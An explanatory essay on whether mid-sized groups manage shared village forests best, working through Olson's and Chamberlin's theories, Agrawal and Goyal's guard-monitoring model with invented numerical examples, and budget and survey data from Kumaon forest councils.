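# Group size and the management of shared forests and irrigation systems: do mid-sized groups do best?

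## Why group size matters for a shared resource

Many rural communities share a forest or an irrigation canal. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have argued over how the number of people who share such a resource affects the way they look after it. Some expect small groups to do better, because their members can easily watch one another and each has a large stake in the result. Others expect larger groups to do better, because they have more money and labour to spend on protection. If both are partly right, mid-sized groups might do best, and several field studies of forests report roughly that.

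Bhagartola, a village of 70 households in the Kumaon hills of northern India, holds 63 hectares of woodland in common. Residents use it for fodder, firewood, animal bedding and building timber. An elected forest council, a *van panchayat*, makes the rules, employs guards and fines offenders. According to Arun Agrawal's *Group Size and Successful Collective Action*, the council raised about 3,800 rupees a year in the 1990s and met about twelve times a year. Pokhri, a village in the same administrative block, has 10 households and 20 hectares of forest. Its council raised 300 rupees a year and met twice. The minutes of its meetings list no offenders, yet members told Agrawal that they struggled to catch people who broke the rules. Agrawal judged Bhagartola the better manager, although much of the theory would predict the opposite because everyone in Pokhri knows everyone else.

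### The problem the villagers face

Both forests are common-pool resources. In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2002) identifies two features of such resources: their yield is finite, so what one person takes is unavailable to others, and keeping people out is costly. Excludability, or how reliably a group can keep out people who do not belong or have not paid, therefore varies from place to place. It is poor around Bhagartola, where only 11 of the roughly 25 villages in the watershed have their own forest council. The others rely on state forests and on illegal cutting in their neighbours' woods.

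Protecting the forest takes collective action, in which members of the group patrol, pay fees, attend meetings and leave trees standing for a result they all share. Each member is also tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the result without contributing. For example, a household that skips its turn on patrol can still collect firewood.

Someone therefore has to monitor how the resource is used. In mutual monitoring, users watch one another. This takes little money, but it takes time, and a household can free ride by leaving the watching to others. In third-party monitoring, the group hires a guard, whom it has to pay every year. When Agrawal asked 30 council heads in the region to list their four main problems, supervision and rule-breaking made up 68 percent of the answers, and low income made up the other 32 percent.

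### Olson's three claims

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument against large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His argument contains three separate claims. A larger group is less likely to act at all. When it does act, it provides less of the shared good than a smaller group would. The amount also falls further short of the best level for the group, which is the level where the burden of one more day's work would equal its benefit to all members combined.

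The reasoning starts from one member's costs and benefits. Suppose a day on patrol saves the village wood worth 300 rupees and costs the patroller 50 rupees in lost wages. In a village of 5 households that divide the wood equally, the patroller's household gets back 60 rupees, so patrolling pays even if nobody else does it. In a village of 10, it gets back 30 rupees, so a self-interested household stays at home, although the village loses a net 250 rupees for every day without a patrol. Olson allowed for exceptions where a group compels its members or uses selective incentives, which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. For example, a council might let only paid-up households cut grass. The dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) links selective incentives to small groups in particular.

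Field researchers added that members of small groups meet often, know what the others are doing and care what the others think. *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, a book chapter by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put online, collects these reasons. Baland and Platteau are less sure of these advantages than many of the people they cite. Rivalries are common in villages, and they suspect that a feud does more damage in a small group than in a large one. Specialists also disagree about what counts as small. Some want groups well below the size of a village. On some communal grazing land in Mexico, where management by the whole community had failed, the most effective grazing associations were extended families.

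The evidence that talking helps is stronger. Ostrom describes laboratory games in which eight people could invest tokens in a common fund that paid less as they overused it. In the version with the greater temptation to overuse the fund, players who could not communicate earned 21 percent of what the group could have made, while those who could talk before every round earned 73 percent. Because every group had eight players, these games cannot show how fast the advantage fades as groups grow.

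### What larger groups have in their favour

Extra members bring extra money and labour. Seventy poor households can pay for a guard that ten could not afford, and a formal model of guards makes this point precise. Larger groups can also keep up a dispute with a neighbouring village for longer, lobby officials, or see a case through the courts. Agrawal thinks this mattered a lot in hills where villages compete for scarce wood. He distinguishes between organising a group and achieving its purpose, since ten households may find it easier to set up a council but still be unable to keep outsiders away. Large groups can also organise if they have strong common norms and leaders whom people accept. The Kuna of Panama, for example, set up and ran a protected area of 600 square kilometres. In a laboratory study, *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams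 (1991) had groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people contribute to a shared account, and their results went against the common view that larger groups do worse. Players in such an experiment cannot use up a resource that others need, so the results are relevant to paying for protection but hardly at all to dividing the harvest.

The most direct theoretical challenge came from Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*. He kept Olson's framework but showed that the claim about the total amount does not hold in general. In his model, each member takes the others' contributions as fixed and chooses his own to suit himself. If the shared good is a normal good, one that people want more of as they get richer, the total rises with group size even though each person gives less. This is due to an income effect: when its neighbours patrol, a household is in effect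 richer, since it enjoys protection it did not provide. It uses only part of that gain to cut back its own effort, so the total still rises.

Suppose each household in a village has 100 rupees and tries to maximize the product of the money it keeps and the village's total spending on the forest. Each household then gives until the money it has left equals the village's total, which for *n* households is 100*n*/(*n* + 1). A household alone gives 50. Four households give 20 each, for a total of 80, and nine give 10 each, for a total of 90. The total rises with the number of households but never reaches 100. Everyone would do best if each household gave 50, for a total of 200 in the village of four and 450 in the village of nine. The four households therefore provide 40 percent of the best level, and the nine only 20 percent. This example supports Olson's claim that larger groups fall further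 short of the best level, but not his claim that they provide less.

How far this applies to forests is debatable. Chamberlin's total rises with group size for "inclusive" goods, where one member's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. For "exclusive" goods, which members use up, he found that the total falls because congestion outweighs the income effect. A village forest has features of both. One patrol covers the same trees whether ten or seventy households depend on them, but more households need more firewood from those trees. Ostrom makes a similar distinction. More members make a system of rules and fines easier to pay for if it costs about the same whatever the group's size, but fights over who gets how much may well get worse.

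Chamberlin also left out fixed costs, and a guard's wage is nearly a fixed cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes goods that grow with each contribution from goods that people get only once there are enough contributions. Hiring a guard may fit the second kind, because a group that raises only half the wage may be unable to hire one.

### How opposing forces can make a curve

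If more households bring more labour but also more trouble, the trouble can come to outweigh the labour as the group grows. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a similar argument in 1962, three years before Olson's book. According to Agrawal, they argued that one kind of cost falls with group size while the cost of coordination rises, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to organise.

An invented example shows how useful patrol work can rise and then fall as a village grows. Suppose each household would give 10 useful days of patrol a year if organizing it took no effort, and each household in the village reduces everyone's useful contribution by a tenth of a day, through longer meetings, arguments about turns and unnoticed shirking. A village of *n* households then gets *n* × (10 − 0.1*n*) useful days a year. That is 90 days for 10 households, 210 for 30, 250 for 50, 210 for 70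 and 90 for 90. Researchers call a relationship like this curvilinear, or an inverted U, and the size at which the outcome stops rising is the turning point, which is 50 households in this example.

The turning point depends on the circumstances. If each household takes off only a twentieth of a day, it rises to 100 households; if each takes off a fifth, it drops to 25. In a real valley, the loss depends on things like how far apart people live, whether they trust their leaders and whether officials back up the fines. A researcher will see a rising line if all the villages studied lie below the turning point, and a falling line if they all lie above it. Agrawal expected protection to improve with size and perhaps to decline in very large groups, but he acknowledged that he took the decline from earlier theory, since none of his five villages was nearly large enough to show it. Most villages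 in the region have fewer than 200 households, and he doubted that coordination would become very difficult at that scale.

Opposing effects of group size produce an inverted U only if the gains from adding members outweigh the losses in small groups and the losses outweigh the gains in large ones. If the order is reversed, the curve is a U. Models can also produce a change of direction through other mechanisms. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, derive one without forest guards, from a model in which members contribute repeatedly but are sometimes unable to. Ostrom offered the curvilinear relationship as a "better working hypothesis" than a straight line. She also thought that debating size by itself meant focusing on the wrong variable, and wanted researchers to ask how size affects the costs and benefits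 that members face.

### What counts as size, and as success

The simplest measure of group size is the number of households, but the number of people is sometimes a better one, and the two can change at different rates. In Tangnua, another of Agrawal's villages, the population grew over two decades while the number of households hardly changed. The group also need not be a village. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) counted the households that together monitored a single parcel of forest in a Chinese nature reserve.

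Success is harder to pin down. A researcher can look at effort per household, at the group's total budget or labour, or at the resource outcome, meaning the state of the forest itself. Agrawal's figures for his five villages do not line up neatly across these:

| Village | Households | Council budget (rupees a year) | Budget per household (rupees) | Wood in the forest (cubic metres per hectare) |
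|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokhri | 10 | 300 | 30 | 179 |
| Tangnua | 21 | 500 | 24 | 166 |
| Kana (two sites) | 25 | 670 | 27 | 116 and 149 |
| Kotuli | 50 | 1,750 | 35 | 301 |
| Bhagartola | 70 | 3,800 | 54 | 205 |

The budget rises with each increase in village size. The budget per household dips and then climbs, which doesn't fit well with the expectation that free riding grows with numbers. Wood per hectare falls from the smallest village to the middle one, jumps at Kotuli and drops again at Bhagartola. The wood figures are not enough to establish a curve, because they cover only five villages, with one measurement of each forest and none from before the councils existed. The forests also differ in altitude and in their mix of trees, and Pokhri's has 2 hectares per household against Bhagartola's 0.9. The councils differ in age too, with Bhagartola's dating from 1939 and Pokhri's from 1989.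 Agrawal rejects age as the explanation, arguing that the two older councils met often and made rules from the start.

The same group can succeed on one measure and fail on another. The FAO chapter describes a grazing association in Lesotho that covered eleven villages. It did well at keeping outsiders off the pasture but far less well at making its own members follow the rules.

The same thing happens in the invented village above. Suppose the forest stays healthy as long as it gets 200 useful days of patrol a year, which any village of 28 to 72 households manages. A study of villages with 30 to 70 households would then find that as group size increases, effort per household falls steadily and total labour rises and then falls, but it would find no link between group size and the condition of the forest.

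## Why mid-sized groups can best afford a guard

In the invented village above, the curve comes from long meetings, arguments and shirking. A village that hires a guard can show the same rise and fall for different reasons, which Arun Agrawal and the economist Sanjeev Goyal worked out. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Agrawal and Goyal 1997) starts with 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas, where medium-sized villages monitored their forests much better than small or large ones. The two then looked for conditions under which a model would produce that pattern, and they published a revised version in 2001. Because they knew the pattern before they chose the conditions, the same villages cannot serve as an independent test of the model, and its assumptions need separate support.

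### When a household pays

The model has *n* identical households and a forest council. The council chooses a level of monitoring, *m*, which could be the number of days a year that a guard patrols. It charges every household the same fee, *c*, to cover the guard's wages. The fee rises with the level of monitoring and falls with the number of households, because more people share the bill. A household that uses the protected forest gets a return, *r*, in firewood, fodder and timber. The council tries to keep out anyone who hasn't paid, and it succeeds with probability *p*, which measures how excludable the forest is.

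A household that pays ends up with *r* − *c*. One that doesn't pay keeps its money and still has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting into the forest, so on average it ends up with (1 − *p*)*r*. Paying is at least as good as not paying when

*r* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)*r*

The *r* on each side cancels, which leaves *pr* ≥ *c*, or

*r* ≥ *c*/*p*

So the return has to be at least *c*/*p*, the fee divided by the chance of keeping a non-payer out. This minimum is the required return. If the fee is 20 rupees and the guard stops half of the non-payers, the forest has to be worth at least 40 rupees a year to each household. If he stops only a quarter of them, it has to be worth at least 80.

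The condition shows whether a household would keep paying while its neighbours paid, but not whether anyone would start. If nobody else pays, one household's fee cannot hire a guard, so the household does better to keep its money. A village can therefore meet the condition comfortably and still have no guard, because each household is waiting for the others to pay. Agrawal and Goyal's 1997 abstract refers to "sustainable" levels of the collective good, and their results are best read as identifying the group sizes at which payment can last.

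### The lower limit

Assumption 1 is that monitoring does no good below a minimum level. A guard who walks the forest one day a month deters hardly anyone, because people can cut wood on the other days. The wage for the minimum level is therefore a lumpy cost, meaning that a group must pay all of it to get any benefit.

It follows that a village with too few households cannot cover the cost of the minimum level of monitoring (Proposition 1). No household will pay more for access than access is worth, even if the guard is perfect, so *n* households will pay at most *n* × *r* in total, where *r* is each household's return from access. If that is less than the cost of the minimum level, the council can only afford monitoring that has no effect, and nobody has a reason to pay for it. With a wage of 800 rupees and a return of 40 rupees per household, any village with fewer than 20 households is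 too small.

The lower limit on group size depends on the return per household staying the same as villages get smaller. Suppose instead that a forest yields 2,400 rupees' worth of wood a year however many households share it. Ten households would then get 240 rupees each and could easily pay 80 each for the guard. The lower limit would disappear, and small groups would have the advantage that Olson expected.

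The proposition holds only if small villages have small forests or each household can use only a limited amount of wood. The second condition is quite plausible, since a family burns only so much firewood however large the forest is. The first is less certain. Pokhri had more than twice as much forest per household as Bhagartola. If only forest area mattered, Pokhri's households would have had more reason to pay, yet each paid less.

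Small villages might also get around the minimum by sharing a guard. Two villages of 15 households could do this, as long as they can agree on who pays when one village thinks the guard spends too much time on the other's trees.

### The upper limit

Assumption 2 is that the required return, *c*/*p*, eventually rises without limit as the number of households grows. Proposition 2 is that nobody pays above some group size. This follows from the assumption because the return from the forest is fixed, so the required return must eventually exceed it. Whether the proposition is believable therefore depends on whether the assumption is.

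The assumption that the required return rises as the village grows is stronger than it looks. A council that keeps one guard can charge each household less as the village grows, because new households pay part of his wage. For the required return to rise, the chance of keeping a non-payer out has to fall faster than the fee. If the village doubles and the fee halves, that chance has to drop by more than half. The council could hire more guards to prevent this, but then the fee would stop falling. The assumption has to hold however many guards the council hires.

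Agrawal and Goyal argue that it gets harder to exclude people as a group grows, partly because people can harvest in teams. One person can cut wood while another watches for the guard, and the number of possible teams grows much faster than the number of households. If each household sends one person, *n* households can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. That is 45 pairs in a village of 10 households, 2,415 in a village of 70 and 9,730 in a village of 140.

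The count of pairs probably overstates the guard's workload, which depends on how many trips people actually make. If every household goes out equally often, 140 households make only twice as many trips as 70. Each household might still be more likely to steal in a larger group, because someone looking for an accomplice has more neighbours to choose from. But this effect levels off once nearly everyone who wants a partner can find one. After that, trips grow in proportion to households, and a council could keep up by hiring guards in the same proportion.

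There are other reasons, besides the teams, to expect the required return to rise with group size. In a village of 20 households, a guard knows who has paid and can recognise an outsider at a distance. In a village of 200, he may need to check receipts. A household that never meets most of its neighbours may also feel less embarrassed about cheating them. None of this shows that the required return rises without limit, but in practice it only has to exceed the value of the forest at a size that real villages reach.

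### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A guard costs 800 rupees a year, the council hires exactly one, and each household's return is 40 rupees. The fee is therefore 800/*n*. The chance of keeping a non-payer out is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*n*/60)²)

which is close to 1 in a tiny village, is one half at 60 households and falls quickly after that. Dividing the fee by *p* gives a required return of 800/*n* + 0.222*n*. The first term is the guard's wage shared among the households, and it shrinks as the village grows. The second comes from the people he fails to keep out, and it grows. A village can sustain payment if the sum is no more than 40.

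| Households | Fee (rupees) | Chance of keeping a non-payer out | Required return (rupees) | Can payment last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0 | 97% | 82.2 | No |
| 23 | 34.8 | 87% | 39.9 | Just |
| 30 | 26.7 | 80% | 33.3 | Yes |
| 60 | 13.3 | 50% | 26.7 | Yes, most easily |
| 120 | 6.7 | 20% | 33.3 | Yes |
| 157 | 5.1 | 13% | 40.0 | Just |
| 200 | 4.0 | 8% | 48.4 | No |

Villages of about 23 to 157 households can keep paying for a guard. In smaller villages, the guard would catch almost everyone who entered without paying, but each family would have to pay twice what the forest is worth to it. The fee in the largest villages is only 4 rupees, but payment doesn't last because a family that doesn't pay still has a 92 percent chance of getting into the forest.

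People are best off in a larger village than the one in which payment is easiest to sustain. A household that pays keeps 26.7 rupees of its return in a village of 60 and 34.9 in a village of 157. As long as everyone pays, each extra household makes the guard cheaper for the others, so members have a reason to let the village grow until it nears the size at which payment collapses.

Changing the wage or the return moves both limits:

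| Guard's wage (rupees) | Return per household (rupees) | Villages that can sustain payment |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 11 to 349 households |
| 800 | 40 | 23 to 157 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 33 to 111 |
| 1,200 | 40 | 60 only |
| 800 | 60 | 15 to 255 |
| 800 | 30 | 37 to 98 |
| 800 | 25 | None |

Halving the guard's wage reduces the lower limit on group size by 12 households and raises the upper limit by 192. In a region with cheap labour and valuable forests, every village large enough to hire a guard may be well below the upper limit.

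The easiest size is 60 in every row because I in effect chose it when I wrote the formula for *p*. If a guard could cope with more people, so that half of the non-payers got in at 90 households rather than 60, the easiest size would be 90. The model therefore gives a reason to expect a turning point somewhere, but only field data can show whether it is at 10 households or 1,000.

In this example, a village either can sustain a guard or can't, so protection would jump up at 23 households and drop at 158 instead of changing smoothly with size. Now suppose villages differ, with returns spread evenly between 20 and 50 rupees. Then 78 percent of villages with 60 households could sustain a guard, compared with 56 percent of those with 30 or 120, 19 percent of those with 20 or 180, and none of those with 10. Plotting the share of villages with a guard against their size would give an inverted U,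 even though protection in each village would still change abruptly with size.

### Why doesn't a large village split?

A council of 140 households could divide its members and its forest into two wards of 70, each with its own guard and list of payers. This would lower the required return from 36.8 rupees to 27.0. If the forest were worth 30 rupees to each household, payment would collapse in the undivided village but survive in both wards. In this example, splitting a village in half lowers the required return whenever it has more than 84 households. A village that could keep splitting as it grew would never reach an upper limit on its size.

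The upper limit therefore exists only if extra guards bring less than proportional gains. In the village of 140, one guard keeps out 15.5 percent of non-payers for a fee of 5.7 rupees. A second guard doubles the fee to 11.4 rupees, so he lowers the required return only if he more than doubles the share of non-payers kept out, to above 31 percent. Two wards that work as separate villages keep out 42 percent. But if the second guard keeps out no additional non-payers, the required return rises to 73.7 rupees.

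Where a real village falls between these depends largely on whether its wards can keep each other's members out. The illegal cutting in neighbours' forests around Bhagartola gives some reason to doubt that they can. A new line through the middle of one wood would probably be harder to defend than an old boundary between villages, because people from the other ward live close by, know the forest and have an ordinary reason to be on the path.

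Someone also has to draw the line between the two halves of the forest. One half will be closer to the houses or have better trees, and whoever gets the other half will object. A council too divided to collect a fee may also fail to agree on a partition. Still, groups do sometimes split, and *Group size in social-ecological systems* (Casari and Tagliapietra, 2018) models the size at which two smaller organisations become cheaper than one large one.

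A group that subdivides can also stay connected. Ostrom listed principles shared by institutions that had managed common resources for a long time. In the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the eighth principle is that where a resource is part of a larger system, people organise monitoring, enforcement and the settling of disputes in several layers, with smaller units inside larger ones. A village could follow this by letting each ward run its own guard while the full council handles disputes between wards. Because Ostrom drew the principle from institutions that had lasted, it shows that large systems can work this way, but not how often villages try it and fail.

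Researchers at NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, also found that subdivision helped when they simulated societies that died out if they overused their environment. Societies divided into several groups were four times more likely to conserve their resources and survive than undivided ones. The result depends on the simulation's rules, and whole societies differ greatly from a village deciding whether to hire a second guard. Still, together with Ostrom's cases, it makes the case for an upper limit on group size weaker than the case for a lower one, because a large village may be able to divide its forest, while a village of ten households that needs a full-time guard can only look for partners.

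### What the model leaves out

Agrawal and Goyal's argument covers only third-party monitoring, as the subtitle of their 2001 article indicates. In their argument, a household chooses between paying the fee and keeping its money, and mutual monitoring is not part of that choice.

This matters most for small villages. Suppose ten households take turns watching the forest, each giving up time worth 15 rupees a year, and six times in ten they manage to keep out a household that skips its turn. The required return is 15/0.6, or 25 rupees, far below the 82 rupees they would need to hire a guard. By Proposition 1 they could not afford a guard, but they could still protect their forest well without one.

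Adding mutual monitoring can change the shape of the relationship between group size and protection. If mutual monitoring works in villages of up to 15 households and a guard becomes affordable at 23, the villages in between have neither. Protection would then be good in very small villages, poor in slightly larger ones, good again in the middle and poor in the largest. It is unclear whether mutual monitoring works in small villages. Pokhri is only one village, but its trouble with offenders suggests that knowing one's neighbours does not by itself protect a forest, especially if some of those taking wood come from elsewhere.

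Repeated dealings can also take the place of a guard. In Wang and Zudenkova's model, a member gives up more by contributing than he personally gains, so nobody would contribute if the group met only once. Members keep contributing because they expect to deal with one another indefinitely. In the basic version of the model, one contribution provides the good for everybody, as when one person passes on a piece of news. A forest needs many days of patrol, so this version fits villages poorly.

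The example also assumes that households are identical. If they aren't, a uniform fee can fail even in a village of the right size. Suppose the forest in the village of 60 is worth 25 rupees a year to each of the 30 households that own no cattle and 50 rupees to each of the other 30. The average return of 37.5 rupees is above the required 26.7, but the households without cattle won't pay because 25 is too little. The other 30 would have to cover the whole wage, at 26.7 rupees each, while the guard still had 60 households to watch. Their required return would rise to 53.3 rupees, so they would stop paying too. The council could prevent this by charging the households without cattle 10 rupees and the others 17, which raises 810 rupees and gives everyone a reason to pay. But it would have to know how much each household gains and get both groups to accept the different fees.

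Agrawal and Goyal also assume that the council already exists. In their model, it sets the fee and hires the guard, and households decide only whether to pay. But setting up a council is itself collective action, since somebody has to call meetings, deal with officials and persuade doubters. If small villages find this easier, as Agrawal suspected, the model leaves out this advantage.

Any study that samples existing forest councils leaves out villages that tried to form one and failed. If large villages often fail, the large villages in the sample will be the unusually well-organised ones, and large groups will look better than they are. If tiny villages set up councils easily but then can't pay for anything, the sample will include many weak small councils.

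## What the records of 28 Kumaon forest councils show

The pattern that Agrawal and Goyal set out to explain comes from village forest councils in Kumaon. Their 1997 paper covers 21 councils, and the revised article covers 28. Every village in the sample already had a council, so the records do not include failed attempts to form one.

### Where the councils come from

The councils grew out of a conflict between villagers and the colonial government over the forests. From the early 1800s, British officials took more and more of the hill forests out of the villagers' control, and between 1910 and 1917 they handed another 2,500 square kilometres to the Imperial Forest Department. They also restricted grazing and the cutting of branches, banned new fields, regulated the fires that villagers lit to improve the grass, and demanded more labour. Villagers refused to obey, and some of the protests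 were violent. The government appointed a committee, which heard more than 5,000 witnesses in 1921, and then passed the Van Panchayat Act of 1931 based on its recommendations. Under the Act, a village could elect a council and take over forest that the Revenue Department had managed. By the 1990s, Agrawal reports, nearly 3,000 councils controlled 35 percent of the hill forests in Kumaon. Close to 1,700 of them were in Almora district.

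The councils later lost much of their power. After the government amended the Act in 1976, a council could fine a rule-breaker only if he consented or a higher official gave permission. For a major dispute, it had to go to court or ask the Revenue Department for help. The department's officers also collected taxes and kept order, and most of them put those duties first.

These limits probably hurt small villages most. A court case costs about as much for 10 households as for 70, so the law added another fixed cost on top of the guard's wage. A small council was also less likely to have the money or influence to get an official to act.

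The councils operate under the same law, and villages in Kumaon farm in similar ways and use similar techniques to harvest their forests. Differences in government or technology are therefore unlikely to explain why one council does better than another.

### What a guard costs

A guard's main job is to stop people from grazing animals or collecting fodder and firewood when they shouldn't. Villagers hardly need a guard to catch large-scale logging, which requires trucks, or the tapping of pine trees for resin, which takes so long that they are bound to notice.

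The main harvest takes place in winter, and Agrawal and Goyal treat four months as the shortest period for which a guard is worth hiring. At 200 rupees a month, four months cost 800 rupees, which they call the critical sum. A guard for the whole year costs 2,400 rupees.

Agrawal's five villages fall on both sides of this line. Pokhri, Tangnua and Kana, the three smallest, raised too little to pay a guard for even four months. Kotuli could pay one for almost nine months, and Bhagartola could pay one all year and have 1,400 rupees left over.

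### Budgets and meetings

Agrawal and Goyal drew their 28 councils at random. The villages had between 10 and 175 households. They called villages with up to 30 households small and those with more than 100 large. The averages below come from the article's figures for each council. The budget columns leave out Kalauta, which has no budget figure. The last column divides the average budget by the guard's monthly wage.

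| Size of village | Councils | Meetings a year | Budget (rupees a year) | Budget per household (rupees) | Months of guard the budget could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 30 households) | 10 | 3.9 | 219 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Medium (31 to 100) | 15 | 6.4 | 2,081 | 31.8 | 10 |
| Large (over 100) | 3 | 3.0 | 850 | 5.6 | 4 |

Medium villages did best on every measure in the table. Their councils met about twice as often as those of large villages and raised more than twice as much money.

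The gap between small and medium villages is the clearer of the two. The averages imply about 20 households in a typical small village and 65 in a typical medium one. The medium village had about three times as many households, and each gave about three times as much, so its budget was more than nine times as large. Higher payments alone would not have closed the gap, because a village of 20 households that paid the medium villages' 31.8 rupees each would have raised only 636 rupees. At that rate, a village needs 26 households to reach the critical sum.

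In the model, a council that can't afford the minimum level of monitoring has no reason to collect anything. Yet households in small villages paid about 11 rupees each. Some of that money may have covered council expenses other than the guard. A month of guarding may also do some good, which would make the minimum less sharp than the model assumes.

Agrawal and Goyal are inconsistent about how many councils could afford a guard. They write that eight raised more than the critical sum, but their table of budgets lists thirteen above 800 rupees. Judging by the averages, the ten small councils raised about 2,190 rupees in total, so at most two of them can have raised over 800. Even if all three large councils did so, at least eight of the thirteen must be medium-sized. So more than half of the medium villages could hire a guard for the winter, compared with at most a fifth of the small ones.

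The same arithmetic gives much less support to the idea that large villages fail. The three large villages averaged 850 rupees, so at least one could afford the minimum, and perhaps all three could.

### Is the fall in large villages real?

The low payment per household in large villages is weak evidence of free riding, because each household pays less when more of them share a fixed cost. A village of 150 households that wanted only the four-month minimum would need 5.3 rupees from each, and the large villages raised 5.6 per household. Their households may have been paying what was asked of them.

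The total budget is more telling, because sharing a fixed cost does not lower the total. A village with more people to watch would presumably want at least as much guarding as a medium one, yet the large villages could buy only four months of it instead of ten. This is the best sign in the data that something goes wrong as villages grow, possibly higher costs of exclusion, as in the model, or trouble collecting fees.

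But the sign depends on at most three councils, which together met nine times a year. If the sample had included one more large village with Bhagartola's budget of 3,800 rupees, the average for large villages would have risen from 850 rupees to over 1,500. Such a village is plausible, since budgets vary a lot even among villages of similar size. Kotuli and Bhagartola are both medium by Agrawal and Goyal's definition, yet their budgets differ by 2,050 rupees, while the average budgets of medium and large villages differ by only 1,231 rupees.

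The number of meetings adds less evidence than it seems to. When a guard reports offenders, the council has to meet to decide on fines and hear complaints, so medium villages may have met more often simply because they had guards. If so, the number of meetings and the size of the budget are not separate pieces of evidence.

### Did small villages need a guard less?

Small villages had about 1.96 hectares of forest per household and medium ones about 0.82. With more than twice as much forest per household, people in small villages might have had less reason to steal wood, and less reason to pay someone to prevent theft. If so, their low budgets were a sensible choice and had little to do with the cost of a guard.

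Agrawal and Goyal reply that controlling for forest area per household made little difference. But they published no regression, which would have separated the effect of group size from that of forest area and given a margin of error for each.

The averages give some support to their reply. A village of 20 households with 1.96 hectares each has about 39 hectares to guard, and a village of 65 with 0.82 hectares each has about 53. The small village has about three quarters as much forest to protect but less than a third as many households to pay for protecting it. Having more forest per household also makes the forest more attractive to neighbours who have none, which matters in a valley where most villages lack a council.

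A larger survey, described below, found a similar pattern. Councils in villages with more land per household hired guards for longer. This is evidence against the idea that people with plenty of land don't bother with guards, but it isn't conclusive because the survey measured all village land, including fields.

Budgets are also an incomplete measure of effort because members can patrol the forest themselves instead of paying a guard, and their labour doesn't appear in the accounts. If small villages do this more, as the argument that small groups find it easier to watch one another suggests, the budget gap exaggerates the difference in effort. However, members of Agrawal's three smallest villages told him that they had trouble catching offenders.

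Councils can also earn money from the forest itself, for example from pine resin, and they use this income to pay for protection. A large budget may therefore be a result of a forest's good condition as well as a cause of it. Agrawal recognised this possibility in his study of five villages but thought it a poor explanation there, because the less successful villages also got much of their firewood, fodder and timber from the council's forest.

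The figures for the 28 councils show how much money each village raised and how often its council met, but not whether the trees in medium villages were in better condition.

### Nine villages and then 279

*Small Is Beautiful, but Is Larger Better?* (Agrawal, 2000) had earlier covered a smaller set of councils, in nine villages. Larger villages did better, up to 75 households. This fits the rising part of the curve but, like the data from the five villages, doesn't show whether results get worse above 100 households.

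For *Market and Population Pressures on Resources* (1997), Agrawal and Yadama surveyed far more villages by post. They sent a two-page questionnaire to the heads of 600 randomly chosen councils in Almora and Pithoragarh, the two districts that hold more than 93 percent of Kumaon's councils. The post office returned 142 as undeliverable. Of the other 458, 313 came back, and 279 were complete enough to use. Some of the councils that did not reply or could not be reached had probably stopped working. If those were mostly very small or very large, the survey makes councils of those sizes look better than they are.

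The average council had 87 member households, and the median was 70. Guards worked for just under six months on average. Survey respondents rated the condition of the forest, which was not assessed by measuring trees, as good in 139 answers and bad in 140.

Agrawal and Yadama then fitted a path model, which estimates several links at once. Group size, for instance, can affect the forest both directly and through how long the council hires a guard. The effects below are standardised, so an effect of 0.13 means that when one factor is higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies between villages), the other is higher by 0.13 of its own standard deviation.

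| Factor | Effect on months of guard | Total effect on forest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Member households | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Village land per household | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Number of tree species | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Age of the council | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Months a guard worked | | 0.76 |

The guard matters far more to the state of the forest than any other factor. Group size has almost no overall effect, and the estimate, 0.02, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

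That tiny number combines two effects that nearly cancel out. Larger groups hired guards for slightly longer, about 19 more days for 74 more households, and the extra guarding improved the forest by about 0.10. But among villages with the same amount of guarding, larger groups had slightly worse forests, by about 0.08. One likely reason is that more households take more wood. Another is that small groups watch one another more closely, which would help their forests but isn't counted in the months of guarding.

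The survey supports the first half of Agrawal and Goyal's argument, that extra households make it easier to pay a guard and that a guard protects the forest. It also shows that a budget is a poor substitute for measuring the forest, since a larger village can pay for more protection and still have a forest in much the same condition.

The effect of guards may be weaker than 0.76. The months of guarding and the assessment of the forest came from the same questionnaire, and a council head who had kept a guard all year might have been inclined to think that it had worked. The survey also recorded each village only once. A village that cares about its forest will hire a guard and also protect the forest in many other ways, and Agrawal and Yadama themselves interpret the guard partly as a sign of that commitment. More meetings were not associated with better forests, which is another reason to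 put little weight on the meeting counts for the 28 councils.

Older councils in the survey hired guards for longer, and the effect of age was slightly larger than that of group size. Agrawal rejected age as an explanation in his study of five villages, but the two largest, Bhagartola and Kotuli, also had the two oldest councils, so the effects of age and size can't be separated in that study.

### Could the survey have missed a curve?

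Agrawal and Yadama thought their method might have missed a curved effect of group size, because it assumes that every effect follows a straight line and they expected very large groups to be hard to coordinate. In the invented village that gets 90 useful days of patrol from 10 households, 250 from 50 and 90 again from 90, the best straight line is flat, although size matters a great deal.

The line would also be flat if size didn't matter at all, so the result for forest condition fits both views. The result for guards is more informative because that line slopes upwards. The survey must also have included many more large villages than Agrawal and Goyal's three.

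As a rough calculation, suppose that 15 percent of the surveyed councils were small, averaging 20 households, 60 percent were medium, averaging 62, and 25 percent were large, averaging 180. The overall average would be 85 households, close to the real one. Suppose also that small councils hired guards for one month, medium ones for ten and large ones for four, which is what the budgets of the 28 councils could buy. A straight line through these points would slope downwards, because the drop from medium to large councils would outweigh the rise from the few small councils to the medium ones. But Agrawal and Yadama's line slopes gently upwards, after allowing for land, tree species and the council's age.

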